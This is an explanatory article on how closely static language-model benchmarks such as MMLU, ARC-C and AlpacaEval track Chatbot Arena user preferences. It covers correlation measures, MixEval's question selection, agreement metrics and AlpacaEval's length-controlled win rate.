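# How well static benchmarks predict user preference for text language models, and whether the result carries over to speech

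## The four tests and how their agreement is measured

Developers compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in two main ways. A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions or instructions on which testers score every model in the same way, with no live user. In an interactive user evaluation, people put their own requests to models and judge the replies. User evaluations are slow, while benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, but user evaluations better show whether people like the answers, which is what many developers want to know. Researchers have therefore measured how closely the two agree. They found correlations above 0.8 for text models in 2024, but a later experiment with models that take speech as input showed no comparable correlation.

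A cheap fixed test would save a lot of money and time if it could stand in for thousands of user votes. One run of the benchmark AlpacaEval takes under three minutes and costs less than ten dollars, according to its documentation. When its developers used paid crowd workers, 1,000 comparisons cost them 300 dollars and took about ten hours, compared with 13.60 dollars and 24 minutes when the language model GPT-4 was the judge. Voters are unpaid on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two anonymous models on their own prompts, but a model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, to get a place on the leaderboard, under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

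Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, sort such tests along two axes. The questions can be fixed or live, meaning newly supplied by users or a new contest. The score can depend on known correct answers ("ground truth") or on somebody's preference between answers. ARC-C, a set of school science questions, is not on their list but clearly belongs in the same category as MMLU.

| | Known correct answers | Preferences |
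|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | MMLU, ARC-C | AlpacaEval |
| Live questions | Weekly programming contests on Codeforces | Chatbot Arena |

AlpacaEval is thus like Chatbot Arena in that both are based on preferences. MMLU and ARC-C lack even that similarity. If their scores still rank models much as users do, that is more surprising, because Chatbot Arena voters don't check answers against a key.

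### MMLU and ARC-C

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) had students collect the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. The test set contains 14,079 of the questions, and five per subject serve as worked examples. One sample question, from high-school mathematics, is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. The options are 75, 76, 22 and 23, and the answer is 76, because both ends count. Other questions are much harder, such as which damaged blood vessel accounts for a patient's low calcium after thyroid surgery.

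In the original procedure, the prompt starts with a line introducing multiple-choice questions on the subject, followed by up to five solved examples and the new question, and ends with "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the tester takes the most probable of the letters A, B, C and D as the model's choice. The score is the percentage of questions on which that choice is right. Random guessing gives 25%. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, scored 43.9%, and crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert level at about 89.8%, relying partly on educated guesses because many of the exams have no published data on how well people do.

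Testers changed the procedure in about 2024, according to *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture by Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3. For finished chat models, they now usually let the model write out an answer and then extract the letter from the text. The two procedures can give different scores, and Lambert notes that a formatting mismatch alone can take a model from 60% to near zero. A model's MMLU score therefore depends on the prompt and extraction rule, so scores collected from several developers' announcements may not be comparable.

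ARC-C is the harder part of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a collection of school science questions from the Allen Institute for AI. (It has nothing to do with ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark with a confusingly similar name.) Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, gathered 7,787 questions written for real school tests, mostly for pupils aged 8 to 13, and ran two simple programs over them. One program searched a large body of web text for a sentence that stated the question together with one of the answer options. The other looked at word association. For a phrase x from the question and a phrase y from an answer option, it computed

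$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)=\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)},$$

where p(x, y) is the probability that the two phrases occur within the same ten-word window, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they had nothing to do with each other. It then chose the option with the highest average. A question entered the Challenge set only if both programs got it wrong. That left 2,590 questions, 1,172 of them for testing.

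A typical question that was kept is "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?" The options are luster, mass, weight and hardness. Luster is correct, but the web text contained no sentence stating this, and "mineral" appears unusually often near "hardness". A question about what a barometer measures was removed because many web pages link barometers with air pressure.

Testers run ARC-C on a language model much as they run MMLU, though some compare the probabilities of the full answer texts rather than just the letters. The score is again the percentage right, and guessing gives about 25% because nearly all the questions have four options. None of the systems that Clark and colleagues tried in 2018 did significantly better than guessing. The filter kept only questions that two simple programs of that year got wrong, so the questions may not be hard for later models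 trained on a large part of the web.

### AlpacaEval in its raw form

AlpacaEval has no answer key. It consists of 805 instructions, picked to resemble what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe how the scoring works. The model under test answers every instruction, and so does a fixed baseline model. An LLM judge, meaning a language model that takes the place of a human rater, then receives each instruction with both answers, in random order because judges can favour whichever answer comes first. It returns a probability that the tested model's answer is the better one. The average of these probabilities is the win rate:

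$$\text{win rate}(m,b)=100\cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[f(z_m,z_b,x)\right].$$

In this formula, x is an instruction, z_m and z_b are the answers of the tested model m and the baseline b, f is the judge's probability, and E is the average over all instructions. For three instructions with judge probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, the win rate would be 50%. A baseline compared with itself also gets 50%, by construction.

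A model's win rate depends on the baseline it is compared with. The first version of AlpacaEval used text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as the baseline and GPT-4 as the judge, and GPT-4 had a win rate of 95.3%. Version 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge, and GPT-4's win rate against this stronger baseline is 23.6%. The choice of baseline matters little for a comparison with user votes as long as all the models in the study faced the same one, since only their relative positions matter.

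To check the judge, the developers had four people compare the same pairs of answers on about 650 instructions. The first version's GPT-4 judge agreed with the human majority 69.2% of the time, while a single human rater agreed with the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time. This is a respectable result for the judge, though it also shows how often people disagree about which of two answers is better. The raw win rate favors long answers, a bias the developers later corrected.

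### Chatbot Arena and the Bradley-Terry model

On Chatbot Arena, the user asks a question and two models drawn at random reply side by side, with their names hidden. The user can continue the conversation, vote for one of the two, or press "tie" or "both are bad". The site shows the names only after the vote. Since its first week in 2023, Arena has counted only votes cast while the names were hidden. It collected 4,700 of them that week. Chiang and colleagues also filter out conversations in which the name of a model or its maker appears, because the name could reveal to the voter which model is replying.

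By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models, or roughly 8,000 votes per model. English accounted for 77% of the conversations. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so a typical vote is based on one question and one pair of answers.

Votes on pairs do not yet give a ranking, because some models meet mostly strong opponents and others mostly weak ones. The site solves this with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns pairwise wins and losses into one strength number per competitor. If model m has strength ξ_m, the probability that it beats model m′ is

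$$P(m \text{ beats } m')=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,\xi_{m'}-\xi_m}}.$$

Fitting the model means finding the strengths under which the votes that users actually cast would have been most probable. Only differences between strengths enter the formula, so one can add the same constant to all of them and nothing changes. For its leaderboard the site puts the strengths on the scale that chess players know from Elo ratings. With R for the rating on that scale, the formula becomes

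$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

For a gap of 100 points, 10 to the power −0.25 is about 0.562, and 1/1.562 is about 0.64, so the higher-rated model should win 64% of the time. The ratings table in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from LMSYS, the research collective that then ran the site, lists GPT-4-Turbo at 1217 and Claude-2.1 at 1118. With a tie counted as half a win, GPT-4-Turbo's predicted share is again 64%, which leaves more than a third of the points for Claude-2.1. Claude-2.1 and the six models below it are within 25 points of one another, and a 25-point gap means a win probability of only about 54% for the higher-rated model.

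In the same update, LMSYS reported that it had replaced the Elo procedure with a Bradley-Terry fit. Elo adjusts both ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. This makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes, but not for models with fixed weights. Since the whole history of votes was also available at once, LMSYS chose a method in which the order of the votes makes no difference. The ratings came out almost the same, but the margins of error became more accurate. Bradley-Terry is still the basis of the leaderboard code that LMArena, the company that grew out of the project, later published.

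### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Each of these tests gives one number per model. One of the first Arena leaderboards, based on 42,000 votes, listed the vote ratings next to MMLU scores. A correlation coefficient summarizes how closely two such columns agree as a single number between −1 and 1. Studies of benchmarks use three different coefficients.

Pearson's r works on the scores themselves and measures how close the models lie to a straight line when one plots one score against the other:

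$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}.$$

Spearman's ρ throws the scores away and keeps only the ranks. It is Pearson's formula applied to the two rankings, and when there are no ties it simplifies to

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where d_i is the difference between the two ranks of model i and n is the number of models. Kendall's τ looks at pairs of models. It is the share of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders:

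$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2},$$

with C the number of pairs in the same order and D the number in opposite orders.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a benchmark ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and users rank them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4.

| Model | Benchmark score | Benchmark rank | Arena score | User rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86% | 1 | 1195 | 2 |
| B | 85% | 2 | 1200 | 1 |
| C | 70% | 3 | 1100 | 3 |
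| D | 51% | 4 | 1000 | 5 |
| E | 50% | 5 | 1005 | 4 |

Four models differ by one rank between the two rankings and the fifth has the same rank in both, so the squared differences add up to 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Five models make ten pairs. The two rankings order A and B differently, and also D and E, but agree on the other eight pairs, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Pearson's r on the scores is 0.997, because the models that change places have nearly equal scores on both measures and the points lie almost on a line.

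So the same five models give 0.6, 0.8 or 0.997 depending on the formula. A τ of 0.6 in one study and a ρ of 0.8 in another may reflect the same level of agreement, so the two figures can't be compared directly, and a "correlation of 0.8" is hard to interpret unless the formula is named. Kendall's τ is the easiest of the three to interpret, because adding 1 and dividing by 2 gives the share of pairs in the same order, which is 80% in the example.

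Dubois and colleagues prefer Spearman for comparing AlpacaEval with Chatbot Arena because the relation between a win rate, which is a percentage, and an Arena rating is a curve. A model wins 50% of the time against an opponent of equal strength, 64% with a lead of 100 points, 76% with 200, 85% with 300 and 91% with 400. The first 100 points therefore add 14 percentage points to the win rate, while the step from 300 to 400 adds only 6. This curvature would lower Pearson's r even if the two rankings were identical, but it doesn't affect Spearman or Kendall.

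### Why the number of models matters more than the number of votes

In all three formulas, n is the number of models, not the number of votes. A study that compares benchmark scores with user preferences for six models has six data points, whether it gathered 600 votes or six million. More votes still help, because they make the estimate of each model's position more precise.

With so few points, chance alone can produce a high correlation. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, and eight of those have a Spearman correlation (ρ) of 0.8 or more with any given ranking. A benchmark that ranked the models at random would therefore reach ρ = 0.8 about once in fifteen tries. With six models, ρ must be at least 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, counting strong correlations in either direction. A correlation of 0.8 is therefore not significant over six models, though it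 easily would be over thirty or forty.

AlpacaEval checked its judges against thousands of human judgments, but those judgments covered only nine models. The GPT-4 judge's leaderboard had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the human one, but AlpacaEval warns that a correlation over nine models is not very reliable and advises against using it as the main measure. The same judge agreed with the human majority in only 69.2% of single comparisons. The correlation can still be high because disagreements about individual answers partly cancel when averaged over hundreds of instructions. A high correlation therefore supports a claim about the order of models, but does not show that the benchmark can tell which of two particular answers a user would like.

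Scores also vary between runs of the same test, much more on some tests than on others. During the work on Olmo 3, Lambert and colleagues ran each benchmark three times on 14 models. The typical spread between runs was 0.22 points for MMLU and 1.24 points for a version of AlpacaEval. Neither spread will change the order of models whose scores are far apart, but a spread of 1.24 points can reverse the order of two models with close scores.

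### The tests in 2026

All three static benchmarks predate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Lambert names MMLU as a standard test for models before chat training and AlpacaEval as one from the chat era of 2022 and 2023. He says that reasoning models have since saturated the old suites, meaning that the best models all score near the ceiling and the tests no longer separate them. The ceiling is usually 90 to 95% because some of the answer keys are wrong. ARC-C, which uses questions for schoolchildren, is if anything easier than MMLU. Frontier developers now rely on harder tests, such as graduate-level science questions and long programming tasks.

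People still run the old tests, particularly on smaller open models, where scores have room to differ. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (May 2026) compares mid-sized models on tests that include MMLU, ARC-C and a machine translation of ARC-C into Italian. The tests for Olmo 3 still included AlpacaEval.

Chatbot Arena has fared better, since users keep bringing new questions. In September 2024 it moved to its own site, lmarena.ai (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024), and became known as LMArena. It was renamed Arena in January 2026, by which time it had more than five million monthly users and 60 million conversations a month. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, puts the annualized revenue from its paid evaluation service at 100 million dollars. Most of the studies that compare it with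 static benchmarks date from 2024, when it was still called Chatbot Arena and the models on its leaderboard still differed widely in their MMLU scores.

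## Comparisons of public leaderboards: where the high correlations come from

*Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (Li, Held and colleagues, 2025) states, as background to its own experiment with speech models, that ARC-C, MMLU and AlpacaEval all correlate above 0.8 with interactive user evaluation. The paper gives the correlation as ρ, presumably Spearman's, and cites only the length-control paper by Dubois and colleagues for all three benchmarks.

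That source clearly supports only part of the claim. Its text and tables give Arena correlations for AlpacaEval, which rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models after a correction for answer length. They give none for MMLU or ARC-C, so any support for the claim about those two tests must come from the opening chart. *MixEval*, a 2024 conference paper by Ni, Xue and colleagues, reports Arena correlations of 0.83 for MMLU and 0.85 for ARC-C.

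### MixEval's comparison of benchmarks

The MixEval paper compares its benchmark with about two dozen others to show how well it tracks user votes. It takes model scores from public leaderboards, excludes any score reported by the model's own developer, and uses a single platform for each benchmark so that all models faced the same test conditions. It then compares these scores with the Arena ratings of 1 May 2024. The costs in the table are for testing one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

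| Benchmark | Scored by | Correlation with Arena | Models shared with Arena | Cost of one run (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixEval-Hard | Answer key | 0.96 | 31 | 0.60 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | LLM judge | 0.95 | not stated | 24.40 |
| WildBench | LLM judge | 0.95 | not stated | 88.90 |
| MixEval | Answer key | 0.93 | 31 | 2.30 |
| Arena-Hard | LLM judge | 0.86 | 34 | 25.30 |
| ARC-C | Answer key | 0.85 | 17 | 0.80 |
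| MMLU | Answer key | 0.83 | 18 | 9.40 |
| MT-Bench | LLM judge | 0.80 | 35 | 10.10 |

The coefficients are Spearman's, at least for the six benchmarks in the paper's full correlation matrix, which leaves out AlpacaEval and WildBench. WildBench uses tasks from real conversations with chatbots, Arena-Hard consists of 500 difficult prompts that users typed into Chatbot Arena, and MT-Bench is a small set of two-turn conversations. Ni and colleagues estimate that evaluating a model on Chatbot Arena costs about $2,937, assuming a price of five cents per vote, a rate taken from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk.

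ARC-C and MMLU share the fewest models with Arena (17 and 18), though both exceed the paper's minimum of 15 for a sufficient sample. By a standard approximation, a ρ of 0.83 over 18 models has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.58 to 0.94. The correlation is clearly positive, but 18 models are too few to show that it is above 0.8, or that the difference of 0.02 between ARC-C and MMLU is more than noise.

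The matrix contains 21 benchmarks with answer keys, and only these two, ARC-C and MMLU, have correlations with user preference above 0.8. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reaches 0.78. The easy half of ARC, which covers much the same topics as ARC-C, reaches 0.58. BoolQ, which consists of yes/no questions that people typed into Google, reaches 0.37, and SIQA, a test about social situations, has a correlation of −0.17. These results vary too widely to support the general claim that answer-key tests predict user preference. ARC-C and MMLU also have the two highest of 21 correlations, most of them measured on 17 models, so their lead probably reflects some chance error as well as real differences between the tests.

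The wide range of ability among the models also raised the correlation. The updated version of Ni and colleagues' paper lists Arena ratings from 927 for MPT-7B-Chat to 1287 for GPT-4o. With a gap that wide, users should prefer the stronger model 89% of the time, and almost any sensible test will rank the two correctly. Later measurements on models closer in ability found lower correlations. Even across the wide range, a benchmark can rank individual models in the wrong order. MixEval-Hard scores Mistral-Large at 50.3% and Claude 3 Haiku at 42.8%, but Haiku's Arena rating is 22 points higher.

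### How MixEval matches questions to user queries

MixEval keeps the answer keys of existing benchmarks but selects the questions that most resemble what people ask. To learn what people ask, the team prompted Vicuna 33B, an open language model, to pick out user queries from part of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This produced about 20,000 candidates. GPT-4 labeled these more accurately, and the team trained Vicuna on the labels. On the team's own test sets, the trained model found over 99% of the real queries, and over 98% of what it flagged was real. It then found two million queries in the full archive, and GPT-4 Turbo kept only the text questions that call for a text answer.

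The next step pairs each web query with a benchmark question. A small language model turns every sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for sentences with similar meanings. For a web query q, MixEval selects

$$f(q)=\arg\max_{b\in B} S(q,b),$$

where B is a pool of questions from 18 benchmarks and S is the dot product of the two embeddings, each scaled to length one. A length limit keeps out questions that come with very long passages. A web query about who succeeded Lincoln, for instance, might select a trivia question about American presidents. The web query then drops out. The tested model sees only the benchmark question, and the answer key decides whether its answer is right, with GPT-3.5 Turbo reading the answer out of the model's text. MixEval has 4,000 such questions, of which 31% come from the quiz collection TriviaQA and 21% from MMLU.

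MixEval-Hard is a subset of 1,000 MixEval questions. Ni and colleagues give each question a difficulty score, the sum of the overall accuracies of all the models that got it wrong, so a miss by a strong model counts for more than a miss by a weak one. They draw questions with a probability that rises exponentially with this score, and reject a draw if it would take the mix of topics too far from MixEval's. None of these steps uses Arena votes, so the 0.96 correlation isn't the result of fitting the benchmark to the votes.

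Selecting questions seems to raise the correlation with Arena a great deal. Scores on the MMLU questions selected for MixEval correlate with Arena at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for MMLU as a whole. The correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.90 for BoolQ and from −0.17 to 0.60 for SIQA. But some of the improvement may be due to different models and test conditions. The full-benchmark scores come from public leaderboards and cover 17 or 18 models for most benchmarks, while the scores on the selected questions come from the MixEval team's own runs, which share 31 models with Arena.

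A better check compares MixEval with two mixtures of randomly chosen questions. One took the same share of questions from each benchmark as MixEval, and the other took equal numbers from every benchmark. Both correlated clearly less well with Arena than MixEval did, so the choice of questions evidently matters, and pooling many benchmarks is not enough.

It is less clear what makes a question good. Ni and colleagues suspect that difficulty plays a part, and an experiment with an LLM judge supports them. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) drew 250 prompts at random from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and the resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of only 0.455 with Arena. The correlation was 0.915 when they instead used 250 WildChat prompts that a language model had rated as specific, complex and demanding.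 Many real prompts are trivial (one of the paper's examples is "hi") and do little to separate a good model from a mediocre one. Resemblance to real queries can't be the full explanation, since BoolQ's questions are also real queries and the full set does badly. Breadth of topics can't be either, because the selected part of a benchmark covers fewer topics than the whole.

Ni and colleagues also partly explain why benchmarks with answer keys can predict user votes. They ran MixEval on base models, which have had no chat training, and found that the scores correlated at 0.95 with those of the finished chat versions. The order of the models on these questions was therefore mostly settled before chat training, though that training made more difference for some of the smaller models.

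### Question weights learned from preferences

Developers can also fit a benchmark to preferences directly. Spangher, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Estimate*, combined parts of MMLU, ARC-C and other public tests into one score that has a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with Arena. They tried several ways of combining the tests and kept the one with the highest correlation. They report no check on models not used in that choice, so the 0.92 probably overstates how well the method predicts user preference.

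Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, did make such a check. Their method, BenchAlign, gives every benchmark question its own weight. If x_i is the list of model i's results on all the questions and w the list of weights, the model's score is the weighted sum

$$s_i=w^{\top}x_i.$$

The weights are those that make the following total as small as possible, over all pairs in which model i is preferred to model j:

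$$\mathcal{L}(w)=\sum_{i\succ j}\log\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right).$$

A pair in the right order with a lead of 2 adds about 0.13 to the total, while a pair in the wrong order by the same margin adds about 2.13. Questions that preferred models tend to get right and other models tend to get wrong therefore get large weights.

The team used the answers of 4,364 open models to about 21,000 questions from five benchmarks. They learned the weights on smaller models and tested them on larger ones. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, the unweighted benchmarks had a Spearman correlation of 0.15 with preferences for helpfulness, and the best single task out of 52 reached 0.49. The learned weights raised the correlation to 0.71 and put 78% of model pairs in the right order, compared with 54% without them.

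However, Gutierrez and colleagues simulated the preferences rather than collecting votes from users. They used reward models, which are programs trained on preference data to rate answers, to score each model's answers to a separate set of instructions. With a different reward model for helpfulness, the correlation for the largest models rose only from 0.04 to 0.33. The result therefore depends heavily on whose preferences the weights are meant to predict, and it does not show how well the method would predict Arena votes. The method also needs data from roughly 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. Some groups of 20 models were enough, but the team found them only by trying many groups and looking at the results.

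### Why published figures for the same benchmark disagree

MixEval's comparison gives Arena-Hard a correlation of 0.86. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, which announced Arena-Hard a few weeks earlier, in April 2024, reported 0.94. A later paper by Arena-Hard's developers gives a third figure for the same 20 models. All the correlations in this table are Spearman's, except possibly the one for AlpacaEval in the first column, whose type is not stated.

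| | Ni and colleagues | LMSYS | Li, Chiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.91 (length-controlled) | 0.92 (length-controlled) |
| MT-Bench | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Models | 34 for Arena-Hard, 35 for MT-Bench | 20 | the same 20 |
| Arena votes | all languages | English only | English only |
| Arena ratings from | 1 May 2024 | 13 April 2024 | 13 April 2024 |

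The most likely cause of the gap is the choice of models, as Ni and colleagues suggest. They used every model on Arena-Hard's leaderboard that had an Arena rating, while LMSYS used 20 top models that were also on AlpacaEval's leaderboard. The Arena category doesn't explain the gap, because when Ni and colleagues used the ratings from English conversations, as LMSYS had, their figure for Arena-Hard fell further, to 0.83. The dates are less than three weeks apart, so they are unlikely to explain it either.

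None of those 20 is a Llama 3 model, for example. The small Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores slightly below GPT-3.5 Turbo on Arena-Hard (20.6 against 23.3), but users rated it about 50 points higher in late May. A few models like this can noticeably lower a correlation.

The correlation also depends on the statistic used. For the same 20 models, Li, Chiang and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.93 for Arena-Hard and a Kendall correlation of 0.80, while they give 98.6% in their abstract. Spangher and colleagues provide a second figure for MMLU, a Pearson correlation of 0.77 with Arena in a study of 14 models. Their p-value (0.0033) would fit 12 models better than 14, so some models were probably missing from that comparison.

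Each team's benchmark ranks first in that team's comparison: MixEval-Hard for Ni and colleagues, the length-controlled AlpacaEval for Dubois and colleagues, Arena-Hard for LMSYS, and the combined score for Spangher and colleagues. Few people would publish a new benchmark that did worse than the old ones, so this needn't mean that anyone acted improperly. But a difference of a few hundredths in correlation is weak evidence that one benchmark is better than another when the developer of one of them chose the models.

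### Agreement that takes confidence into account

The Arena-Hard paper also objects to using Spearman's ρ on its own, because it doesn't account for uncertainty in the scores. A developer choosing between two versions of a model needs to know whether a small difference in score is real, and a high ρ over 20 models doesn't show that.

LMSYS therefore proposed two other measures. Both start from confidence intervals, which come from resampling the judgments at random many times and recomputing the scores. *Separability* is the percentage of model pairs whose 95% intervals do not overlap. *Agreement* considers the pairs that Arena itself can separate. A benchmark gets +1 for such a pair if it also separates the two models and puts them in the same order as users, −1 if it separates them in the opposite order, and 0 if its intervals overlap. The average is the agreement score. (The later paper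 defines agreement as an average over all pairs, including those that Arena can't separate. By that definition no benchmark could score above 85.8%, which is Arena's own separability, yet the paper reports 90.9% for Arena-Hard. The calculation must still have followed the original rule.)

MT-Bench does very badly on these measures. Its Spearman correlation over the 20 models is 91.3%, but the post's table gives its agreement as 26.1% and its separability as 22.6%. The post's text also gives 22.6% for agreement, probably by mistake. The later paper gives 26.6% for agreement.

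The fall seems to happen because MT-Bench can't tell most of the models apart. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so a separability of 22.6% means that MT-Bench separates 43 pairs, while Arena separates 163. If MT-Bench ordered all 43 pairs as users do, its agreement would be 43/163, or about 26%, which is almost exactly what LMSYS found. So when MT-Bench does separate two models, it hardly ever puts them in the opposite order from users.

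This is a weakness for a developer comparing two similar models, but it is partly due to the number of prompts. MT-Bench has 160 and Arena-Hard has 500, a difference that would make Arena-Hard's intervals nearly 1.8 times narrower even if its questions were no better. Narrow intervals also don't show whether the judge's verdicts match users' preferences. When LMSYS replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as the judge for Arena-Hard, separability fell only slightly, from 87.4% to 83.7%, but agreement with user preferences fell from 89.1% to 66.7%, and the Spearman correlation fell from 94.2% to 77.0%.

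LMSYS added a third measure, the Brier score, to penalize misplaced confidence. LMSYS used the intervals to compute the probability that one model would rank above another, then averaged the squared difference between this probability and the Arena result, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. Arena-Hard scored 0.07, slightly ahead of a random sample of 20,000 Arena votes at 0.08. MT-Bench scored 0.09 and length-controlled AlpacaEval 0.11, although AlpacaEval's agreement was 81.2%. The Brier score penalizes confident mistakes more than uncertain predictions, so MT-Bench was the better predictor of the two by this measure.

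## AlpacaEval's preference for long answers and how it was corrected

Asking a model to write more could raise its raw AlpacaEval score. Dubois and colleagues ran six models through the benchmark once with the plain instructions, once with the added sentence "Answer with as much detail as possible", and once with a request to be as concise as possible without dropping necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline, scored 50.0% with the plain instructions, 64.3% when asked for detail and 22.9% when asked for brevity. Claude 2.1 rose from 15.7% to 24.4% when asked for detail, passing Mixtral (18.3%) and an older GPT-4 (15.8%), both run with the plain instructions.

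AlpacaEval's developers knew early on that length mattered, but they did not correct for it at first because their human raters also tended to prefer longer answers. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, when two answers differed by more than 30 characters, the raters picked the longer one 64% of the time and the original GPT-4 judge did so 68% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the human majority in 62.2% of cases, compared with 65.7% for a single human rater. The developers suspect that the raters' preference for length reflects how the ratings were collected more than what people want, since the crowd workers often put style ahead of factual accuracy. The shared preference does little harm if nobody exploits it, but a public leaderboard gives model developers a reason to do so.

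### How a score can follow user votes and still be easy to inflate

The raw win rate had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena. That figure describes models as their developers released them, at their usual answer lengths, so it doesn't measure the effect of deliberately changing the length of one model's answers.

A judge that favors long answers can rank models correctly and still be open to manipulation. Suppose five models have a true quality of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 points, and their answers average 1,000, 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 and 1,400 characters. The judge measures quality correctly but adds one point for every 50 characters. The scores are 30, 42, 54, 66 and 78, so the ranking is correct. If the developer of the middle model lengthens its answers to 2,600 characters without improving them, its score rises to 82 and it takes first place.

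The bias doesn't distort the ranking in this example unless someone exploits it, because the better models also write longer answers. Length and quality are less closely linked in real models. On the nine models with human ratings, always preferring the longer answer produced a ranking with a Spearman correlation of only 0.27 with the human ranking. The judge's ranking reached a correlation of 0.94 with Arena's, so the judge almost certainly responded to quality as well as length.

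The correlation also covers only 38 of the more than 120 models AlpacaEval listed. A model without an Arena rating could rank too high on the leaderboard without affecting the correlation.

### The causal question and the regression

Dubois and colleagues ask what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers had been as long as the baseline's. Medical researchers face similar questions, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure other than through weight loss. *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*, a review of epidemiological studies, defines the quantity that answers such questions, the controlled direct effect, as the average change in an outcome when the exposure changes but an intermediate variable (the mediator) is held at a fixed level. For AlpacaEval, the exposure is which model wrote the answer, the mediator is the difference in length, and the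 outcome is the judge's verdict.

Nobody has to rewrite the answers to equal length to estimate this. A model writes more than the baseline on some instructions and less on others, and a regression can use this variation to estimate how much length contributed to the verdicts. If Δ is the tested model's answer length minus the baseline's, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the tested model m to the baseline b on instruction x is

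$$q=\mathrm{logistic}\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta)}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right),$$

where logistic(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

The model term, θ_m − θ_b, represents a general difference in strength. With only this term, the formula would be the Bradley-Terry model that Arena uses. In the instruction term, γ_x measures how hard instruction x is for the baseline, and the ψ coefficients determine how much this matters for the model under test. For instance, the baseline may be much better at programming than at other tasks, and the regression would be less precise if it ignored this.

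To compute the length term, Dubois and colleagues first divide the difference in length by its standard deviation. They do not subtract the mean, so zero still means equal length. They then apply the function tanh, which flattens large differences. It gives 0.76 for one standard deviation, 0.96 for two and 0.995 for three. This fits the plausible idea that going from one paragraph to three affects a judge more than going from ten to twelve. The coefficient φ sets the size of the effect for each model and can be negative if a judge favors the shorter answer.

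The corrected score, or length-controlled win rate, comes from setting Δ to zero, which removes the length term:

$$\text{winrate}^{LC}(m,b)=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{logistic}\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right)\right].$$

This example uses invented numbers and ignores the instruction term. A model has a model term of −0.4 and a φ of 0.8, and its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Its length term is therefore 0.8 × 0.76, or about 0.61. The two terms add up to 0.21, and logistic(0.21) is 0.55, so the raw win rate is 55% and the model appears to beat the baseline. Removing the length term leaves −0.4, and logistic(−0.4) is 0.40, so the model would win only 40% of the time at equal length. Even longer answers would barely raise the raw win rate, which is 59% at two standard deviations and can never exceed 60%.

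Dubois and colleagues chose this form partly because the result still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself gets exactly 50%, and if A beats B 40% of the time, B beats A 60% of the time. Dividing a score by answer length would usually destroy both properties. The formula also predicts win rates for pairs of models that the judge never compared. If another model in the example had a model term of −1.0 against the same baseline, the first model would beat it with probability logistic(0.6), or about 65%.

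### Fitting in two stages

For a leaderboard of M models and N instructions, 3M + N coefficients must be fitted to the judge's M × N verdicts. With 128 models and 805 instructions, there are 103,040 verdicts, which is plenty of data to fit 1,189 coefficients.

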